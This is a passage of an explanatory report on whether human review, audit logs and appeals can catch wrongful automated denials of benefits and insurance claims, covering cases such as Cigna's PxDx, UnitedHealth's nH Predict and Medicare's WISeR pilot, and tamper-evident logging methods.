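In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to choose which of three teachers should lose their contract. Each teacher had a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The officials were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The experiment did not test how often officials would notice a wrong prediction.

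An earlier experiment in the same study, with 904 members of the public, found that people followed a prediction more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that the childcare benefits scandal, which was then in the news, had made officials alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

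Staff in actual welfare offices may have less room to disagree with the software. From 2014, Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system. Explanations included lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors. Nobody had shown that the software was right 99% of the time, as it would need to be to justify so few changes.

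The best evidence that caseworkers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the software when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

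These workers knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's history, which helped them notice the errors, since a low score for an alarming case looked odd. They also reduced one form of bias. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' actual decisions produced a 9% gap. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers' decisions were more accurate, because nobody knows the correct rate for either group.

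A reviewer might be less likely to catch mistakes in the claims from people with two surnames, because a wage record that seems to show hidden earnings doesn't look odd the way a low score for an alarming case does. The reviewer would have to suspect that the record was incomplete or belonged to someone else, and then check.

### Do officials do better without the software?

People who decide without a machine also make many mistakes, as their disagreements show. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared US asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian had a 5% chance of winning asylum with one judge and 88% with another. Differences between the cases could hardly explain such a gap.

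Decisions about disability benefits also vary, though less. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used differences in how strict US examiners are to estimate that, for about 23% of applicants, the initial decision depended on which examiner they got. If two examiners would decide the same case differently, at least one of them would be wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which one.

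An agency might try to catch a reviewer's mistakes by having a second person check the reviewer's work. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, ran such a program for nearly 15 years. It picked 5 to 10% of its judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

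Because decisions were selected for review at random, the process worked like an experiment. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus compared reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. If review had corrected serious errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the higher court should have overturned fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable difference in either, and the sample was large enough to make this result precise.

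The Board also used the review to measure its own accuracy. Every error the team flagged lowered that figure, so the program's two purposes conflicted. From internal records, the researchers concluded that this design probably explained the lack of effect. The attorneys were qualified and worked on quality review full time, so expertise alone did not make the review effective.

This study did not involve software, so it shows that automation bias isn't the only reason for weak review. It is therefore fair to compare an automated system that has a poor reviewer with an official who also has a poor reviewer. In Michigan's MiDAS, 44% of the fraud findings that involved an employee were wrong, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. The employees may have handled different types of cases, though.

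### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes the best-known example of nominal review. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which compared the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, the system set the claim aside for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial.

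According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The 20-minute reviews assumed for the agency in the running example would have taken 100,000 hours. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would take about 20 hours at the average speed.

A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each one for that long. Nobody could have opened the patients' records in a batch like that. The doctors were approving the output of a rule, and their signatures added no information about the individual patients.

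Most of the denials could still have been correct under the policy if the list was medically sound and the bills were complete. But a doctor who opened the record might have found a second diagnosis that justified the test and that the clinic had left off the bill. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple matching tool for common, low-cost procedures, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster. Cigna also pointed out that the check took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Patients could still receive a bill, however.

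Some patients sued, arguing that their policies promised a medical director would judge whether care was necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. PxDx would have satisfied a rule that only a doctor may deny a claim, so if software is allowed only to approve claims, the rules also need to say what a doctor must do before denying one.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

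A reviewer may read the whole file and still have little freedom to disagree with the model. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a model called nH Predict to estimate length of care for patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who went from the hospital to a nursing facility.

In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Ross and Herman of STAT reported that managers set a target for staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the number of days the algorithm predicted, and tightened it to 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a caseworker's average, the caseworker could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home early. Either way, a caseworker who used independent judgment risked missing the target.

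The family of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage. UnitedHealth denies this and says the tool helps staff, families and care facilities plan for a patient's needs, while doctors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

The lawsuit also alleges that the tool has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and because very few patients appeal, it can't be taken as the error rate for all denials.

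According to a 2026 order on evidence from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, federal law displaced several of the claims, but the patients can still argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the lawsuit largely depends on whether they did.

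The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over performance reviews, pay records and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for the staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. These records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool, so the patients will find it easier to show how staff used the predictions than that the predictions were wrong.

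The District of Minnesota court also noted a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the patients' account, but other policies may have changed too, which is partly why the judge ordered records from before the company used the tool. At the time of the order, the parties were still collecting evidence, and the court had not approved the case as a class action. It also had not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, which it said the parties could argue later.

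### Who reviews denials in Medicare's pilot?

Medicare's WISeR pilot requires a clinician to review every denial, but it also creates a financial reason to deny. *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026) reports that some Washington doctors doubt the reviews are real. The state medical association's policy director said these doctors believe a trained physician would never make some of the denials they see. Their doubts are a reason to investigate, though doctors also disagree with human reviewers and have an interest in getting paid.

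It is unclear who makes the final decisions. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an unnamed engineer at one of the companies says that CMS employees do. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. GAO's legal conclusion carries more weight than one anonymous account, but neither shows who looked at a particular patient's record.

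The companies receive a share of averted spending, which may also reward them when patients give up. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, quotes GAO's finding that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". That wording appears to include requests from patients who never appeal, and the rule against paying companies for overturned refusals doesn't help those patients.

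The penalty for poor quality looks too small to offset this incentive. Suppose a company keeps 15% of the savings and denies 1,000 procedures that cost $1,000 each. It earns $150,000. If hasty reviews led to the maximum 10% cut that EFF found in the program's documents, it would earn $135,000. Denying another 112 procedures would more than make up the difference. The companies might still review carefully for fear of losing the contract, and CMS has shown it is willing to pressure them.

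Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. EFF obtained the letters through its lawsuit and released them in October. Hanson describes what they contain:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The initial deadline was three days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients, according to CMS.
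- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the rules.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and said technical problems had not affected its clinical reviews. The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer, though Virtix told Howie that any pilot program has challenges.

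The letters to Virtix matter most for judging human review. A missing portal is a software problem, but a clinician who has read a record and found a reason to refuse should be able to write that reason down. A blank letter leaves the patient and CMS without evidence that anyone reviewed the case, though it doesn't prove that nobody did, because the software could have lost the text.

### Denial rates by contractor

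The companies' results differ widely. The head of Humata, which covers Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that the company approves 88% of requests immediately. A doctor and a nurse review the other 12% and approve many of them, so its final denial rate should be below 12%. Healthcare Dive reports that in Texas, where the company is Cohere, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. EFF included these figures in its lawsuit, citing *The Washington Post*. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in its first three months.

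The Texas reviewers seem to have done more than click "confirm". Of every 100 requests, the first stage left 38 unapproved, and people then approved 22 of those, or 58%. They didn't necessarily catch 22 mistakes, though. In an approve-only system, the software may hold a request because a document is missing, without recommending a denial, and the clinic may then have supplied the document.

The gap between Virtix and the others is harder to explain. The companies review the same group of services under the same Medicare coverage policies, although some services are included only in certain regions and doctors' habits vary by state. Repeated submissions may also inflate Virtix's denials. CMS could test these explanations by sending the same 200 requests to all six companies and comparing their decisions. Any difference in denial rates could not then come from differences between patients.

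### What happened to patients' care

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Neprash and Barnett compared how often Medicare patients received the targeted services in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country, before and after the pilot began. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the University of Minnesota's summary of the study, reports that relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15% in the first six months, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%.

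The researchers also checked services that CMS had planned to include but then left out. Use of those did not change significantly, which supports the conclusion that the approval requirement caused the decline. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reproduces the raw figures:

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
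| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Planned but never included | −2% | +5% |

Services left out of the pilot also did about 7% worse in the pilot states (0.98 ÷ 1.05 = 0.93). That difference may be chance, but if it reflects some other trend in those states, that trend would also account for part of the measured effect on the targeted services.

The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the drop in other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett suggests that doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system. Delays may also explain part of the early drop. Hospitals affiliated with the University of Washington told Howie that approvals that used to take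 one to three days were taking 15 to 20.

Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. It also can't separate care that was denied from care that doctors never requested. A doctor who expects a dispute may stop recommending an injection, and human review affects only patients whose doctors submit a request.

The pilot is still running. GAO also ruled in May that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first, which allowed the pilot's opponents to force a vote on repeal. In July 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot a month earlier, but Congress passed a temporary spending law without the ban. That law expires on December 11, and Democrats, who led the repeal effort, take control of both chambers in January. If the pilot survives, it could grow. A 2025 planning document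 that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. For some of these, a slow review would do much more harm than it would for a quarterly injection.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer first needs enough time to open the file, compare it with the reason for the denial and contact the claimant if something is missing. An agency can estimate how long this takes by timing careful reviewers on a sample of real files. If they average 20 minutes, a reviewer who averages two is probably not making the same checks. Very simple denials may take less time, so the agency should compare reviewers with similar cases.

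Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the software. Overturning a denial should take no more paperwork than confirming it, and nobody should have a target for how often they agree. The Allegheny workers overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission, so some extra steps are tolerable. A target like the one alleged at UnitedHealth is worse, because it penalizes reviewers for doing their job well. Paying the reviewer's employer for denials has a similar effect, even if the reviewer receives none of the money.

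The timing of the machine's advice also matters. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in fictional criminal cases with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice, although they disliked the designs that worked best.

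A 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues found a smaller difference. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw an AI's diagnosis first and 82% when they wrote down their own first, compared with 75% without AI. The results are compatible, because the AI in that trial was usually right and seeing a correct answer early does no harm. For proposed denials, an agency should worry more about cases where the software is wrong. It could show the reviewer the claim and supporting documents, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the software's result.

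This would help with the surname problem only if the documents included something besides the faulty wage record. A reviewer who sees only the mismatch will probably reach the same wrong answer as the software, even when working independently.

Even a good reviewer may stop noticing mistakes when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. More accurate software could therefore make reviewers less effective, since they would see errors less often.

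Airports test security staff by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays they inspect. A benefits agency could do the same with planted test cases, which are files with a known correct answer that look like ordinary proposed denials. Some should be wrongful denials and others correct ones, so that a reviewer can't score well by overturning everything. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted wrongful denials in a year, their true catch rate is roughly 50% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who just clicks "confirm". Test cases must never lead to a letter to a real claimant, and they should include the kinds of mistakes the agency has found before, such as surname mismatches.

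The agency should also track how often each reviewer overturns the software, but this rate can be misleading on its own. In the running example, about 111 of every 1,000 proposed denials are wrong. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Denials overturned | Wrongful denials caught | Correct denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms almost everything | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Overturns cases at random | 111 | 12 | 99 |
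| Checks the facts | 111 | 95 | 16 |

The first reviewer's low override rate is a warning sign if the agency knows roughly how often the software is wrong. The other two reviewers have the same override rate, but one catches 11% of the wrongful denials and the other catches 86%. Planting cases whose correct outcome is already known would reveal the difference.

An agency learns more from override rates when it breaks them down by group. In the example, a good reviewer would overturn about 37.5% of the denials of people with two surnames and 9.1% of the others. If reviewers overturned 9% in both groups, they would be missing most of the wrongful denials of people with two surnames. Equal override rates look fair, so the agency could discover this only by planting test cases with two surnames or re-deciding a sample of that group's denials.

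Someone other than the manager responsible for the accuracy figure should run these tests. Otherwise a reviewer who finds many mistakes makes the manager look worse, as happened at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

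## What should be logged, and what can a log prove?

An agency can tell a careful reviewer from one who just clicks "confirm" only if it records what each reviewer does. These records, some of which the law requires, also let an investigator work out months later why the agency denied a claim and which others it denied for the same reason.

### What each record needs

A record is complete if someone who has never seen the case could use it to reconstruct the denial. The table shows a hypothetical record for Ana Ruiz Soto, a claimant with two surnames. The agency's software matched her claim to the wages of a different woman, Ana Ruiz.

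| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | February wages of $1,900 for "Ana Ruiz", state wage database, retrieved March 3 | Whether the wages were hers |
| Versions | Matching program 2.1, model 4.2, eligibility rules of January 1 | Which other claims went through the same versions |
| Score and threshold | 74, with refusal above 70 | How close the decision was |
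| Reason given | Unreported wages in February | Whether the reason follows from the inputs |
| Reviewer | Reviewer 17, who opened the claim form only | Whether the reviewer saw anything beyond the software's result |
| Time spent | 48 seconds | Whether there was time to check |
| Override | None | How often this reviewer disagrees with the software |
| Notice | Letter mailed March 5 | Whether she had time to appeal |
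| Appeal result | Reversed May 20, after she sent payslips | Which input was wrong |

The agency has to save a copy of the wage data, not just a link to the database. If an employer corrects its report in April, anyone who follows the link in May will see different data from what the software used. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording how the public influences AI systems, calls for strict versioning of data and models for a similar reason.

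Once Ruiz Soto wins, the agency can search for every denial in which matching program 2.1 relied on a single surname. Most of the 6,000 people wrongly denied in the running example should turn up in that search, although only 120 of them appealed.

The appeal result belongs in a new entry that refers back to the March entry. If staff edited the March entry instead, nobody could later see what the agency had believed when it denied her benefits.

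### Why "immutable" means tamper-evident

An audit log is an ordinary computer file, although software companies often describe these logs as "immutable". Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that people can rewrite logs to show events that never happened. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest record-keeper from altering or destroying its own records, and aim instead to make the changes detectable.

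The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a code.

In a hash chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging what AI agents do, uses essentially this formula:

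hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ∥ means "joined to", and H is the hash function.

A toy hash chain can be checked with a calculator. Each record is a claim number followed by 1 if the reviewer opened the file or 0 if they didn't. To get a record's hash, add the previous hash to the record, square the result, divide by 9,973 and keep the remainder. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

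- Claim 101, file opened: (0 + 1,011)² = 1,022,121, which leaves a remainder of 4,875.
- Claim 102, file not opened: (4,875 + 1,020)² = 34,751,025, which leaves 5,093.
- Claim 103, file opened: (5,093 + 1,031)² = 37,503,376, which leaves 4,896.

Suppose a manager wants to hide that nobody opened the file for claim 102, and changes 1,020 to 1,021. The hash for that claim becomes 6,911. The hash for claim 103 then becomes 6,112, although the manager never touched that record. Anyone who knows that the chain used to end in 4,896 can tell that someone has altered it.

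The toy function has only 4,987 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false record with the same hash as the original. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results.

### Finding one decision among 1,200,000

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that an early claim belongs to a chain of 1,200,000 records, an auditor has to work through every record after it.

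A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the agency first hashes each one to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It then hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, and H3 and H4 together to get H34. Finally, it hashes H12 and H34 together to get the root, a single code for the whole log.

To prove that the third record is in the log without revealing the other three, the agency gives the auditor that record plus H4 and H12. The auditor hashes the record to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, and combines H12 with H34 to get the root. If the result matches the root that the agency published earlier, the record was in the log and nobody has changed it since.

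The proof took two extra hashes for four records, and each doubling of the number of records adds one more. Twenty hashes are enough for 1,048,576 records and 21 for 2,097,152, so the agency can use 21 hashes to prove that any one of its 1,200,000 decisions is in the log. At 32 bytes each, they take up 672 bytes, less than a short email.

Crosby and Wallach developed a version of the tree that can also prove that a log has only grown. An auditor who holds the roots from January and June can confirm that the June log still contains every January entry, unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, they estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in the log, whereas their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

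Computing time is a weak excuse for not doing this. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could log a year of the agency's claims in about 11 minutes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries a second. Even a hash chain listed in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), which handles about 130 records a second, would need less than three hours for the same claims.

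### Who keeps the latest hash

The manager in the toy example could cover up the change by replacing the old hashes with 6,911 and 6,112. The altered chain would then be consistent, and only someone outside the agency who had kept the number 4,896 could expose the fraud.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticizes a commercial cloud logging service because it can detect tampering only if users trust its operator, which doesn't help when the operator is a party to the dispute. In a benefits appeal, the agency that keeps the log is always a party.

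A court or an ombudsman could hold the latest hash, or the agency could publish it in a newspaper. The agency could also print the hash on every denial letter, so that thousands of claimants would hold evidence whether or not they understood it. The holders need to compare hashes because, as Crosby and Wallach warn, a dishonest record-keeper could show different people different versions of the log.

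Entries logged since the last published hash can still be changed, and deleting the newest ones is easiest. About 600 denials would be exposed to tampering at any time if the agency published a hash every day, but nearly all 225,000 could be if it published only one a year.

Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system for AI agents that grants no permission until it has safely stored a record of the decision. A benefits agency could similarly block any denial letter that lacks a record number. A claimant with a letter could then prove that a record should exist.

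### Committing to a rule in advance

An agency may have good reasons to keep a rule secret, for example so that fraudsters can't work around it. But people affected by a secret rule can't tell whether the agency changed it after they complained.

Kroll and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency combines its rule with a secret key to compute a short code, and publishes the code in a way that fixes the date. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. If a court later orders disclosure, the agency hands over the rule and the key, and the court can check whether they match the code. An agency that had since replaced a discriminatory rule with a neutral one would fail the check.

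An agency can do more with commitments by adding a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the classic example, two millionaires learn which of them is richer without finding out how much the other has. An agency could publish one commitment to its rule, another to a claimant's data and a third to the outcome, then prove that applying the rule to the data produces the outcome. The public could confirm that one rule decided all 1,200,000 claims without seeing the rule or anybody's wages.

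This proves consistency, which is only part of what claimants need. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have passed such a check, because the government applied the same unlawful income averaging to people across the country. In Idaho, a proof could have shown that the state applied its secret care formula correctly to everyone, but it would not have revealed the faulty records behind the formula. *Accountable Algorithms* acknowledges that software can match its specification even if the specification is unlawful or bad policy.

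An agency could also commit to gibberish instead of its rule, or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved but not how. It could assume that the missing rule would have hurt the agency's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

### Proving that a hidden model is fair

Researchers have extended these proofs from single decisions to whole models. *FairZK* (2025) lets an owner prove that a model meets a mathematical measure of fairness while keeping the model secret. The method uses the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and summary information about the people it will assess. It produced a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. A model of that size is large for scoring claim forms, but language models usually have billions of parameters.

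Such a certificate may also depend on assumptions that don't hold once people use the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) addresses this problem, aiming for a certificate that remains valid even when the model's owner tries to cheat. For example, an owner could certify a fair model and then use a different one. An agency could rule this out by linking every decision in its log to a commitment to the certified model.

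For benefit decisions, choosing what to prove is harder than building the cryptographic proof. As discussed earlier under selective labels, a common fairness test always finds a gap of zero if an agency runs it only on people it approved. A zero-knowledge proof of that result would be impossible to forge but would provide no evidence of wrongful denials. A proof that covered only the scoring model would also miss the error in Ruiz Soto's case, which happened earlier, in the matching program.

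### Replaying a language model's decision

An investigator who reruns a fixed-rule program on saved inputs should get the same answer each time. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second run may turn a denial into an approval.

The standard remedy is to record the seed, the starting number from which the software derives all its random choices. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, records the seed and a hash of the model.

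Staff must not choose the random seed. If a model refuses a claim in 30% of runs, someone who tries ten seeds has a 97% chance of getting at least one refusal. Kroll and colleagues suggest combining a random number that the applicant writes on the form with one that the agency committed to long before, so that neither side controls the result.

Even the right seed may not reproduce the output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can matter. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may group its calculations differently between runs, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. The company that supplies the model may also update or withdraw it.

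An agency should therefore save the complete instructions, documents and output at the time of the decision. Rerunning the model can still test how stable the decision was. A denial that recurs in 97 of 100 runs was at least consistent, but one that recurs in only 55 was close to a coin toss. When a model's output varies between runs, it also takes many runs to check whether correcting a fact would change the result, which was one of the conditions suggested earlier for a checkable reason.

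### Permanent records and the right to erasure

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organizations erase their personal data. A hash chain seems to make this impossible, because deleting a record breaks the chain just as tampering would.

The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. *Mandato* can store hashes of sensitive values in the log, while the agency keeps the values in an ordinary database. The agency can then erase the values later without breaking the chain.

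A plain hash can still reveal the original data. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion of them. An ordinary computer could hash every one within minutes and look for a match. To prevent this, an agency can add a long random key to each value before hashing it, and destroy the key when it erases the value.

Another approach allows deletion but makes it accountable. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that a record-keeper can remove old entries under an agreed rule, such as deleting everything older than seven years, and prove that it removed nothing else. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, a proposal for auditing government records kept under secret rules, combines "accountable deletion" with protection against back-dating.

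An agency that has deleted the inputs can still prove that a record existed, but it can no longer show why it refused the claim. It should therefore keep its evidence for at least as long as it can reopen a case. If an agency searches six years of old claims for fraud, as Michigan's did, it should have to produce its own records from those years too.

Reviewers also have a claim to privacy. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* warns that signed entries can expose people to coercion and allows pseudonyms. A staff number such as "Reviewer 17" lets an auditor compare reviewers without publishing their names.

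### Faithful records of false information

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows the harm that can follow when people assume computer records are true. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), bugs sometimes made it show losses that never happened, and some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system was introduced. The Post Office nevertheless insisted the data was always accurate. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands responsible for money that was never missing.

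Tamper-evident records would have solved only part of this. Fujitsu's *Database Security in Horizon Online* (2017) notes that reviewers from Deloitte had found it theoretically possible for a few "Super Users" to change or delete a branch's transactions without the postmaster knowing. If the postmasters had held regular hashes of their accounts, they could have detected such changes. They might also have spotted missing records. The Independent reported that a Fujitsu developer told the inquiry the audit data supplied for one Court of Appeal case lacked 13 transactions.

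But a hash chain would have preserved the false losses too, because the bugs created them before anything reached the log. It might even have helped the prosecution, since a jury could easily mistake proof that nobody had altered a record for proof that it was true.

English law made the records harder to challenge. Anyone relying on computer evidence once had to show that the computer had been working properly, Baroness Chakrabarti explained in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) says courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A postmaster who couldn't examine how Horizon worked could hardly find such evidence. Hansard records that Chakrabarti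 withdrew an amendment to end the presumption in March 2026, and that a fellow supporter expected the government to address the problem through court rules instead.

That presumption applies to criminal trials, but an appeal judge in a benefits case could make a similar mistake. Ruiz Soto's log entry, though complete and unaltered, would still contain another woman's wages.

Entries about human review need the same caution. "Approved by Reviewer 17" proves only that someone using that account clicked a button. Recording the time spent and the documents opened makes a fake review harder to hide, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so the agency still needs planted test cases.

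A log of decisions also leaves out people who never got a decision. Bill Curry, the Oklahoma rancher who has not gone back to the clinic to fill in a form, may not appear in any count of denials. An agency can partly fix this by logging unfinished applications, missed interviews and abandoned calls. Missouri's call data included callers whom the phone system had cut off, which helped the people suing the state show how many calls the system had turned away.

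## What makes an appeal able to correct a wrong denial?

An appeal is the only one of the three safeguards that a person denied benefits can start. A log may show that the agency denied Ana Ruiz Soto because of another woman's wages, but nobody at the agency has a reason to open that record until she complains, and most people who are denied benefits never complain.

### How many people appeal

According to KFF data, Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of them (about 470,000), and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those (about 380,000). Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million, although the appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019.

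People with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appeal far less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims and 263,000 appeals. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials.

The best figures for a public benefit come from Medicaid managed care, in which private plans run the program for a state. *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites a federal finding that people appealed 11.2% of prior authorization denials in 2019. About a third of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*. In Iowa, people appealed only 1 denial in 2,000 in fiscal 2021.

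| For every 1,000 denials | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Medicaid managed care, 2019 | HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the insurer | 115 | 112 | 3 |
| Denials the insurer overturned | 93 | about 37 | 1 |
| Denials the insurer upheld | 22 | about 75 | 2 |
| Cases that went to an outside decision-maker | 22 | 1 or 2 | 0.07 |

The HealthCare.gov column covers bills for care that patients had already received, and the other two cover requests made beforehand. Insurers deny many bills because they are duplicates or lack information, and a clinic can often fix the problem by sending a new bill. So not every unappealed denial in that column left a patient owing money.

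Surveys give a much higher appeal rate than insurers' records. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of the privately insured adults who reported a denial in 2025 said they had challenged it. The survey asked about care that a doctor had recommended, and people probably remember the denials that mattered to them, whereas insurers' records count every rejected bill.

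KFF found that in 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans. Like the denial rates from the same data, these averages aren't comparable with the 2024 figures. A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, because the clinic may have left a document out of the original request. The overturn rate also doesn't show how many unchallenged denials were wrong.

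### Who drops out, and why

People in the Commonwealth Fund survey who had not appealed often thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had the right to one, or did not know whom to contact. TechTarget reports that in an earlier survey by the fund, 45% of those who had not appealed did not know their rights, 40% were unsure whom to contact and 23% had no time.

Even fewer people know about the later stages of an appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of marketplace customers knew they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

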